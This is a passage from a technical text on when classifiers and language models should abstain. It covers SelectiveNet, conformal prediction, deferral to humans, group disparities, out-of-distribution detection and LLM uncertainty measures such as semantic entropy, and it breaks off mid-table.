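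They compared ways of improving a network's confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant. It made the scores much better calibrated but left the shortfall largely unchanged. It can reorder a few predictions when there are more than two classes, but the effect is small. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because predictions on which the networks disagree move down the ranking. Histogram binning, another recalibration method, does harm because it gives all predictions within a range of scores the same value, so the system has to choose among them at random.

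An engineer can also test whether a ranking can be improved by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts the errors better than the original confidence scores do, those scores omit usable information. Rabanser and Papernot relate this to "multicalibration", which requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups of inputs as well as overall.

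### Training the selector with the predictor

The simplest method, called softmax response, withholds a trained network's prediction when its highest class score falls below a threshold. The network learned to classify every input, including those on which it will later abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare this to studying all ten topics for an exam that requires answers to only five of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may well do better.

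SelectiveNet is a network with three outputs on a shared body. One predicts the label and another decides whether to release the prediction. Training minimises the error on released predictions and adds a penalty if coverage falls below the target c:

selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)².

The third output, used only during training, must predict the label for every training example. Without it, training would narrow to a convenient fraction of the examples before the network had learned useful features, and the network would then fit the wrong examples.

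On CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for softmax response. That is roughly 69 errors instead of 84 on the 8,000 test images answered out of 10,000. The engineer has to train a separate network for each target coverage to get this gain.

Both methods initially missed their coverage targets. With a target of 75%, softmax response made predictions for 64% of the test images and SelectiveNet for 80%. The threshold for softmax response came from the training images, on which a network tends to be more confident than on new ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv fixed this by setting the threshold on separate images, which don't need labels. By their formula, 1,000 such images are enough to keep coverage within about 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

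Later papers reported further gains. Deep Gamblers trains the network with an extra "abstain" class. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds this class, and gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels. It compares the error rates of all four methods on CIFAR-10, taking the other methods' results from their original papers.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
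| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

Self-adaptive training already made fewer errors at full coverage, so part of the improvement is unrelated to abstention. With a perfect ranking, its risk at 95% coverage would have been 1.1%, and SelectiveNet's would have been 1.9%. Their actual risks were both about 2.3 points higher, so the better classifier accounts for the whole difference between them at that coverage. At 90% coverage, a perfect ranking would have removed every error for both, so self-adaptive training selected better there.

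Most of these comparisons used a few image datasets. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, whereas earlier studies had compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets. They found no clear winner, and most differences between methods were not statistically significant. The best choice depended on whether the user cared most about errors, meeting the coverage target, spreading abstentions across classes or handling unfamiliar inputs. A threshold on an existing network is therefore a sensible place to start, and an ensemble is worth trying if the organisation has the resources to run several networks. Joint training is worth using only if it performs better on the organisation's own data.

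### Error guarantees from conformal prediction

A low selective risk on a test set is only an estimate. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed, offers a guarantee without assuming a particular data distribution. It produces a set of possible labels for each input, and the user chooses how often the set may omit the true label.

The method uses a "nonconformity score", which measures how strange an example is compared with known examples. For a tumour, this could be the distance to the nearest known tumour with the same label. Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 labelled tumours for calibration. For a new tumour, the program assumes the label "benign", computes the score and counts how many of the 99 have a score at least as high. If 39 do, the p-value is (39 + 1)/100 = 0.40. The program then does the same for "malignant" and finds 2, which gives a p-value of 0.03.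 The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level ε. With ε = 0.05, only "benign" remains, so the system can give that as its answer.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for abstaining when there are two classes. The system rules out any label under which the input looks too strange, and answers if exactly one label remains. If both labels remain, it makes an ambiguity rejection. If neither remains, it makes a novelty rejection.

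The level ε is not the error rate of the answers that the system gives. Suppose that ε is 5% and the program processes 1,000 tumours, producing 600 sets with one label, 390 with both and 10 with none. About 50 sets should omit the true label. Sets with both labels never do, and empty sets always do, so about 40 of the 50 omissions fall among the 600 answers. Their error rate is 6.7%. The general formula that the paper proves is

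σ = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single),

where σ is the error rate of the accepted answers. An engineer can estimate it without knowing any true labels, by counting the empty and single-label sets. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, earlier papers had used several different formulas, none of them correct for the setting in question.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples, old and new together, is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution, but many situations still violate it. If a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, the later images differ systematically from the earlier ones and the guarantee no longer holds. Ordinary confidence scores can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, so this limitation is not a reason to prefer them.

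The formula is exact only in an online setting, where the program learns the true label after each prediction and uses it for the next. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues admit that this has little practical use, because a system that is about to see the answer hardly needs to predict it. With a fixed calibration set, the guarantee becomes weaker: with probability 1 − δ, the sets omit the true label at a rate of at most ε, provided that the program runs at the stricter level

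ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

where h is the number of calibration examples. With 500 examples, as in one of the paper's experiments, and δ = 5%, the correction is 5.5 percentage points. It is therefore impossible to guarantee a 5% rate this way, and getting the correction down to one point takes about 15,000 examples. The paper then puts ε̃ into the numerator of the formula for accepted answers. This looks like a slip, because the derivation supports only the larger ε, and it would make the bound too optimistic.

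A system with a guarantee can also end up answering few inputs. On one dataset, a simple nearest-neighbour version produced a single label for at most about 40% of the inputs at any confidence level, and had to abstain on the rest.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same cost. When a person takes over the case, the cost depends on how often that person is right. Suppose the person's time costs t and they are right with probability q. Deferral then costs t + (1 − q)w on average, and substituting this for a in Chow's rule gives

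answer when p > q − t/w.

With w = 10 and t = 1, the threshold is 0.89 for an expert who is right 99% of the time, 0.8 for one who is right 90%, and 0.5 for a trainee who is right 60%.

The person's accuracy can also vary from case to case, so a single threshold on the model's confidence may not be enough. Suppose a model is 85% sure about one X-ray, of a kind that radiologists read correctly 99% of the time, and 70% sure about another, of a kind that they read correctly 60% of the time. It should defer on the first and answer on the second, even though it is more confident about the first. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cites three papers from 2019 and 2020 on training models to abstain on examples that human experts are more likely to get right.

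Such training needs records of how people decided similar cases and an independent check of whether they were right. The fitness-to-drive records lack that check. The calculation also assumes that people are as accurate on deferred cases as they were in the records. Whether this holds depends on how they behave when a system withholds its advice.

### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 810 of 900 people in a large group and 45 of 100 in a small one. With a confidence threshold, it answers for 700 people in the large group, 679 of them correctly, and for 50 in the small group, 20 of them correctly. Accuracy among the people it answers for rises from 85.5% to 93.2% overall but falls from 45% to 40% in the small group, and the gap between the groups grows from 45 to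 57 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real data, using five datasets with spurious correlations, in which a feature usually accompanies a label without defining it. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss the condition in patients without a tube, who may not have been treated yet.

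Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets. In CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour from celebrity photographs, accuracy fell for the group with the lowest accuracy as the system abstained more. In MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the system answered only half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. A second way of computing confidence gave similar results.

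A confidence threshold withholds the model's least confident answers, so it raises accuracy for a group only if the group's errors are concentrated among those answers. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions of confidence, accuracy in a group rises steadily with the threshold if the model is right at least half the time when it answers every case, and falls steadily otherwise. In CelebA's worst group, the model was wrong more than half the time even when it answered every case.

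Group distributionally robust optimisation is a remedy applied during training, before any abstention. It trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. In experiments, models trained this way had much more similar accuracy across groups when they answered every case, and abstention then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. The method requires group labels for the training data, which are often impossible or unlawful to collect, and developers must know in advance which groups matter.

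Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that deferring uncertain cases to people is "far from a neutral fix", because uncertainty concentrates in under-represented groups. If a bank's model abstains more often on applicants from a small minority, a larger share of them have to wait for a loan officer and are exposed to any prejudice the officer has. Some researchers therefore design rules that balance abstentions across groups, but a system can withhold the same share of answers from two groups and still make more errors in one of them.

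*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that such checks usually cover only broad groups and miss disparities among smaller subgroups. It proposes instead that predictions for a small subgroup be consistent with the broader groups to which it belongs. The system abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction, so a lack of examples alone does not trigger abstention. This keeps small subgroups from being left without answers, but it assumes that their members resemble the broader group, which may be false for the subgroups that an average serves badly.

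Conformal prediction allows a separate error level for each group if the system can observe group membership, as with age or sex. Each group then needs its own calibration examples. With 50 examples, no p-value can be lower than 1/51, or about 2%. If the hospital demands an ε of 1%, the program can never exclude a label for anyone in that group, so it will abstain on all of them.

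## How can a system tell that a case is unlike those it learned from?

A confidence threshold prevents errors on unfamiliar inputs only if the classifier's confidence drops there, and often it rises instead. Take a classifier that uses a single tumour measurement, x, scaled so that benign and malignant are equally likely at 0. All its training cases lie between −2 and 2, and it computes the probability of malignancy as

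p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)).

This gives 73% at x = 0.5 and 98% at x = 2. At x = 10, where the classifier has no data, it gives 99.9999998%. With the 80% threshold from the earlier example of Chow's rule, the system would abstain when x is between about −0.7 and 0.7, where it has plenty of training cases, and answer at x = 10.

Training fixed the boundary between the two classes, and the classifier's confidence grows with distance from it. A reading of 10 could come from a huge tumour or a broken sensor, and the predicted probability p would be the same in both cases. As Hendrickx and colleagues explain, classifiers of this type model only how the label depends on the input. They contain no information about how common such inputs were in training, which novelty rejection requires.

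### Confidence far from the data

Many neural networks can make high-confidence predictions on inputs far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. The gaps between the class scores then keep growing, and the probability of one class approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in that region.

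Recalibration does not remove the effect. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 would halve the exponent in the tumour example, but p would still be 99.995% at x = 10.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. Networks do, however, give confident predictions on some meaningless images. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks avoid high confidence far from the training data. These networks compute their scores from an input's closeness to the training cases, so as that closeness decreases, their confidence falls towards an even split between the classes.

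### Measuring familiarity directly

A system can also measure how far an input is from the known cases. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) do this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, using a network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the class scores. The program scales the features of every training image to length 1 and stores them. It computes a new image's features in the same way, then finds the distance to the k-th nearest stored set. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the program rejects the image. The threshold comes from familiar data alone and is usually set so that the program accepts 95% of it.

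In the tumour example, suppose the training values run from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and k is 5. If held-out tumours are spread evenly over the same range, 95% of them have their fifth-nearest training value within 0.3, so the threshold is 0.3. The five training values nearest to x = 10 are 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6. The fifth is 8.4 away, so the system abstains.

The drawback is that the 5% of held-out tumours the system rejects all lie above 1.9 or below −1.9, where the classifier is about 98% confident and probably right. A system that applies both thresholds answers only between about 0.7 and 1.9 on either side of zero.

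Mahalanobis distance needs less storage, because it summarises each class by its mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For features z, the squared distance to a class is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

and the program uses the nearest class. With one feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the malignant tumours have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, x = 10 is 15 standard deviations away. With several features, a given difference counts for more in a direction where the training cases vary little. The method works best if each class forms an elliptical cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption on a network's features and rejected it.

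A density model instead estimates how probable each input is under the training data, and rejects inputs with a low density. But density depends on which quantity is recorded. If tumour radii are spread evenly between 1 and 3 cm, every radius has the same density. If an engineer records cross-sectional areas instead, the largest tumours have a third of the density of the smallest, although the tumours are the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also found that a better density model can be a worse detector. When they degraded a model of image features, it detected unfamiliar images better.

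An ensemble can flag inputs on which its members disagree. This fails at x = 10 if the members are all logistic models of the same form. With slopes of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 instead of the single slope of 2, all three assign a probability above 99.9999%. More flexible models may disagree more, but Li and colleagues point out that extra training data makes the members agree more, even on inputs unlike any of that data. Ensembles improved the ranking of familiar inputs in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, so they are probably more useful for detecting ambiguous inputs than unfamiliar ones.

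Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare two distances. Their program first drops the training cases of each class that lie in sparsely populated areas. The trust score is then

distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

Suppose the remaining malignant tumours lie between 0.1 and 2 and the benign ones between −2 and 0. At x = 1.04, the score is 1.04/0.04 = 26. At x = 10, it is 10/8 = 1.25, so a threshold of 2 would reject the input. But because the score is a ratio of distances, it can be high even for an unfamiliar input. An input that is 10 units from one class and 100 from the other is far from both, yet it scores 10. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible one, which can itself be wrong on ambiguous cases. In experiments,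 the score outperformed the classifier's own confidence with low and medium numbers of features, but performed less well with high numbers.

### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues call the distance check on x a separated rejector. It runs before the classifier and uses no information from it. It works with any existing classifier, saves computation on rejected inputs, and gives a clear reason for each abstention. But it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes, so it would pass an input at x = 0 however often the classifier was wrong there.

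A dependent rejector, such as a confidence threshold, uses the classifier's output or internal workings. It can be added to an existing classifier and can detect ambiguity, but it is only as good as the measure it uses. Sun and colleagues' method is in practice a dependent rejector, because it uses the classifier's own features to compute distances. If training did not lead the network to represent some difference between inputs, the distances will not reflect that difference.

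An integrated rejector, such as SelectiveNet, learns together with the classifier as a single model. This often requires a new training algorithm, and users can't easily tell which part of the model caused an abstention.

Engineers can combine rejectors by having the system abstain whenever any of them rejects an input. If users also need to know why the system abstained, the order of the checks matters. An input can be far from all known cases and still lie near the boundary between two classes, so both rejectors would reject it. Running the distance check first would label the input as novel rather than ambiguous, which is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to inspect the sensor.

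### Detecting small differences

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "out of distribution". *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes far cases, such as images of digits given to a classifier of everyday objects, from near ones, which belong to unseen but similar classes. Near cases are much harder to detect. Sun and colleagues trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With their best training method, the detector wrongly accepted 11% of images on average across five standard sets of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, it wrongly accepted 39%.

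Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning the features that separate cats from dogs, so cats and dogs overlapped almost completely in its feature space. Mahalanobis distance, used as a novelty score, detected the dogs barely better than chance. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar one, was 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

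They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based scores wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The results for text were even worse. A model trained on MultiNLI accepted over 95% of inputs from SNLI and over 92% from another dataset. SNLI poses the same task as MultiNLI with different sentences, so accepting its inputs may well be harmless. A wider problem with such benchmarks is that they count every change of dataset as something to detect, even when the classifier could cope with it.

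Li and colleagues conclude that detectors based on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong thing. These detectors can show that an input produces unusual feature values or an uncertain label, but neither means that the input comes from a different source. I think this is a sound warning against expecting a general detector, but detectors can still be useful for particular applications. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases. The best method fine-tunes the network on a score that combines its outputs for all classes. It improved detection over plain confidence without reducing accuracy on familiar images.

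One remedy is to show the system examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. Another version trains the network to be uncertain about a large set of outside images. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most of the benchmarks tested, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should have classified.

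Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that the usual way of testing hides how much a detector depends on the unfamiliar data used to fit it. Researchers often fit a detector on part of an unfamiliar dataset and test it on the rest, so the detector can succeed by recognising that dataset. Lee and Kang compared this with a test on a dataset the detector had never seen. Their baseline, VarRatio, requires no fitting to unfamiliar data. It compares a case's distance to the nearest class with how much its distances to all classes vary.

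| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VarRatio, no fitting | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, fitting a detector to all features appears to raise its AUROC by 9.8 percentage points, but the gain on a new dataset is only 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it appears to raise AUROC by 13.7 points but lowers it by 6.1 on a new dataset. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results this way. A buyer should therefore ask whether a detector's test included a whole source of unfamiliar inputs that its developers had not used for fitting.

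### Selective prediction after a change in the data

A system may also face gradual changes that affect every input, such as a new scanner. Rejecting every input would be safe but useless, so it matters whether the system's confidence is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with increasingly severe corruptions, and on tissue slides from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the corruptions became more severe, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved. Abstention no longer isolated the easy inputs, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The shortfall already allows for the drop in overall accuracy, so its growth means that the classifiers' confidence became a worse guide to their mistakes as those mistakes became more common.

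Better scores can help a system recognize unfamiliar cases. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports that its likelihood-ratio scores gave the best trade-off between risk and coverage for two large pretrained image models. It also reports gains for a standard ImageNet network, which suggests that the gains do not depend on large-scale pretraining.

Formal guarantees cover only some differences between old and new data. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) sets out a guarantee on selective risk for "covariate shift", in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not. It also assumes that no kind of input is more than B times as common in the new data as in the old. If patients over 70 made up 10% of the old scans and make up 40% of the new ones, their ratio is 4, and the old scans can be reweighted to match. If the new scans include children and the old ones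 had none, the ratio for children is infinite and no reweighting can help. The guarantee therefore does not cover cases without precedent. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no robustness to shift for its guarantee.

New labelled data can fill such gaps, but it takes time to collect. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems based on language models, assumes that a labelled batch may arrive after each new phase of use. It updates the model only if the update improves accuracy on the new phase without reducing accuracy on earlier ones. Until the batch arrives, answers still depend on the old model and its threshold.

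### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on large and varied data generally improves detection, because the model learns more features that might separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but it does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested the largest version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data, on a benchmark where the unfamiliar images closely resemble the familiar ones. A linear detector using the model's features fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, even though it was trained on examples of both kinds of image.

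*Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes results for two methods that use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, without further training. Both reach an average AUROC of about 91% on four sets of unfamiliar images. But at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, one wrongly accepts 43% of unfamiliar images and the other 35%. A method with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many unfamiliar cases at the threshold an engineer would use.

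"Unfamiliar" is also harder to define for these models. A nearest-neighbour detector needs the training cases, and companies that use a commercial language model usually have neither its training documents nor its features. A company could instead measure how far a question is from its own file of past questions, but that can differ from the distance to the training data. A question about Roman law may be far from anything in an insurer's file but well covered in the model's training data. A question about a policy introduced last week may closely resemble hundreds in the file, although the model has never processed a document about that policy.

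Even with complete access to its training data, a system would still need a way to measure how far a new case is from the old ones. Two texts can share most of their words and still differ on the point that matters, as with a nurse's question about a child's dose and a leaflet on adult doses. After a court overturns a decision, a question about the law may be identical to one asked the day before, so the distance between them is zero even though the old answer is now wrong.

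The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the web shops, where the lack of a fake payment option was enough to leave a shop undecided. People had listed the important features of the shops in advance, whereas Li and colleagues tried to find those of image networks automatically. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images. Features chosen for one unfamiliar dataset also made detection worse on others.

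## How is a language model's uncertainty measured?

A company using a commercial language model usually can't measure how far a question is from the training data, but it can look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output. This is harder with generated text than with a classifier. A tumour classifier that gives "malignant" a probability of 60% gives "benign" the other 40%, but a language model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words) and can word the same answer in many ways.

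*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning. Suppose someone asks two models how long a passenger has to sue under the Montreal Convention. The correct answer is two years. Model A gives 30% each to "Two years", "2 years" and "24 months", and 10% to "Three years". Model B gives 30% each to "One year", "Two years" and "Three years", and 10% to "Five years". No answer from either model has a probability above 30%, so a system with an 80% threshold would withhold both models' answers. But model A gives a total of 90% to answers that mean two years, so its uncertainty is mainly about wording.

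Splitting the probability can make a model give the wrong answer. If "Two years", "2 years" and "24 months" had 20% each and "One year" had 40%, a program that picks the most likely wording would choose "One year", even though the correct meaning had 60% in total. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) documents this pattern in nine models, for example when the probability of one name is spread over "Saint" and "St". In 16% to 47% of the false outputs, depending on the model, the correct concept had a probability of at least 20%.

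### Token probability

The probability a model assigns to its answer is the uncertainty signal that takes the least computation. A program calculates it by multiplying the probability of each token in the answer, given the tokens before it. The model already computes these token probabilities, so the signal requires almost no extra computation.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer scores 73% and a 20-token answer scores 12%. The geometric mean is 90% for both, but it can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. A sentence with 19 routine tokens at 99% and a date at 30% averages 93%.

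Many commercial providers don't release token probabilities, but a user can run the answer through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities instead. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which can be misleading if the two models differ in knowledge or style.

Even the right model's probabilities measure its confidence in the text, not whether the text is true. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions can generate "I don't know" as confidently as a correct answer, so a program has to detect refusals separately. The paper reports that the signal reversed on questions about citations and concludes that these questions need an external lookup. Schwartz's request for case law was a question of this kind.

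### Asking the model

A model can also assess an answer after generating it. One way to do this is P(True), which *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). A program gives the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. This takes one short extra call and requires token probabilities. A cruder version needs only the model's text reply. It asks the model to choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure" and converts the choice to 1, 0 or 0.5.

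How well P(True) works depends on the model. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that it did about 12% better with Qwen3 models than with Llama 3.2 models, and about 10% better with the larger model in each family than with the smaller one.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, as in "Confidence: 78%". This requires only the model's text output and adds a few tokens. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, caution that the number may reflect a learned style of communication instead of the model's actual uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) links overconfident false answers to a mismatch between how much uncertainty a model expresses and how much its answers vary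 in meaning.

### Calibration and ranking

Wang and Zhang tested four ways of stating confidence on GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, using three sets of open-ended questions. They measured ranking with AUROC, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (chance is 50%). They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy. A lower ECE is better.

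| How the model states its confidence | AUROC, one response | AUROC, five responses | ECE, one response | ECE, five responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One number, after reasoning | 72.2 | 80.8 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| A number for each of two candidate answers | 74.6 | 82.0 | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Shares for several candidates and "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 77.1 | 82.5 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Words such as "I am not very sure", converted to numbers | 69.8 | 79.0 | 25.4 | 14.6 |

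Asking the model to divide its confidence among competing answers helped, probably because it made the model compare them. Combining five responses helped more but takes about five times as much computation. Asking the model to express its confidence in words worked worst, so a developer who needs a score is better off asking for numbers.

A model can be well calibrated and still rank its answers poorly. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-5-mini was right 95.6% of the time. When it gave one confidence score per answer, its ECE was only 1.0, but its AUROC was 68. Good calibration is easy here because giving every answer a confidence of 95.6% would produce an ECE of zero.

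Qwen3-4B had the opposite problem on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When its confidence was measured from verbal hedges in five responses, its AUROC was 84.6, but its ECE was 36.7. It was right only 27.4% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 64%. An 80% threshold would accept too many wrong answers. Recalibration on labelled answers could fix this, but it would do little to improve GPT-5-mini's ranking on CoQA.

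### Agreement among samples

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a program can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If a model asked for a date gives a different one each time, it probably has little basis for any of them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures this disagreement by meaning instead of wording.

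The program first samples several answers. A second model then tests whether one answer implies another, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups. In the simple version, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, this is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose ten answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1:

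H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. H is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all differ. In the Montreal example, the entropy over wordings is 1.31 for both models. Grouping the answers by meaning lowers it to 0.33 for model A but leaves it at 1.31 for model B.

Two answers count as equivalent only if each implies the other. "Two years from the date of arrival" implies "two years", but "two years" doesn't imply that the period starts on arrival. The program may therefore treat these as different answers and report uncertainty about the limit, even though they differ only in detail.

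Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes 90 tests. The original method also weights the groups by token probability. *ShED-HD* (2025) points out that the version that only counts answers works without access to the model's internals.

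Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it is 0.90 whether the system releases an answer from the group of six or the one that matched no other. SelfCheckGPT, another sampling method, compares the released answer with the sampled answers. An answer with the majority meaning would match 60% of the samples, and the outlier only 10%. This comparison is more useful for deciding whether to release a particular answer.

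### Repeated errors

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the right answer ten times. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another attempt may well give a different one. Wrong answers that come from a misconception learned in training don't vary in this way. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the measure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the scores overlapped so much that AUROC was only 58%.

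Models can also be confidently wrong about things they answer correctly under other conditions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found such errors using several measures of certainty, including semantic entropy. Lowering the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) from 1 to 0.5 produced more of them. This is partly expected, because a lower temperature makes samples more alike whether or not they are right.

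The answers in a small sample can also agree by chance. If a model gives an answer with a different meaning one time in ten, the chance that ten samples all have the usual meaning is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With five samples, as in several of these experiments, it is 59%. Taking more samples makes chance agreement less likely but doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Comparing its answer with another model's might reveal such an error, though two models trained on similar text may share a misconception. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which even a weaker second model added useful information.

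### Probes and trained scorers

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, to predict whether an answer is right. It needs only one response and adds almost no computation once trained, but it requires access to the model's internals. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes reached AUROCs of 77% to 92% on TruthfulQA, compared with 58% for semantic entropy.

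That comparison favours probes because they learn from answers labelled right or wrong, while semantic entropy uses no such labels. As with Lee and Kang's novelty detectors, a fair test of a probe should use questions from a new source. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, so they need no correctness labels. Once trained, they also need no repeated sampling, but even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would score an error as certain if the model repeated it consistently.

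Developers can also train a separate model to score answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their system generated 96 solutions to each problem. A second model, trained on people's judgements of individual steps, scored them and helped choose one. The system abstained if the chosen solution's score was below a threshold.

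When the system answered every problem, its error rate was 14.1%. Abstaining on 30% of the problems cut the error rate on the rest to 2.7%, and abstaining on half cut it to 1.5%. On the 1,319 test problems, abstaining on 30% meant roughly 25 errors instead of 186. The system withheld about 396 answers, some 235 of which would have been right, so about 59% of the abstentions were over-abstention. The result is now mainly of historical interest because models have become much better at such problems. But it showed early on that a score from a trained checker could identify most of a language model's errors, at least where people can check every step.

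### How the signals compare

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
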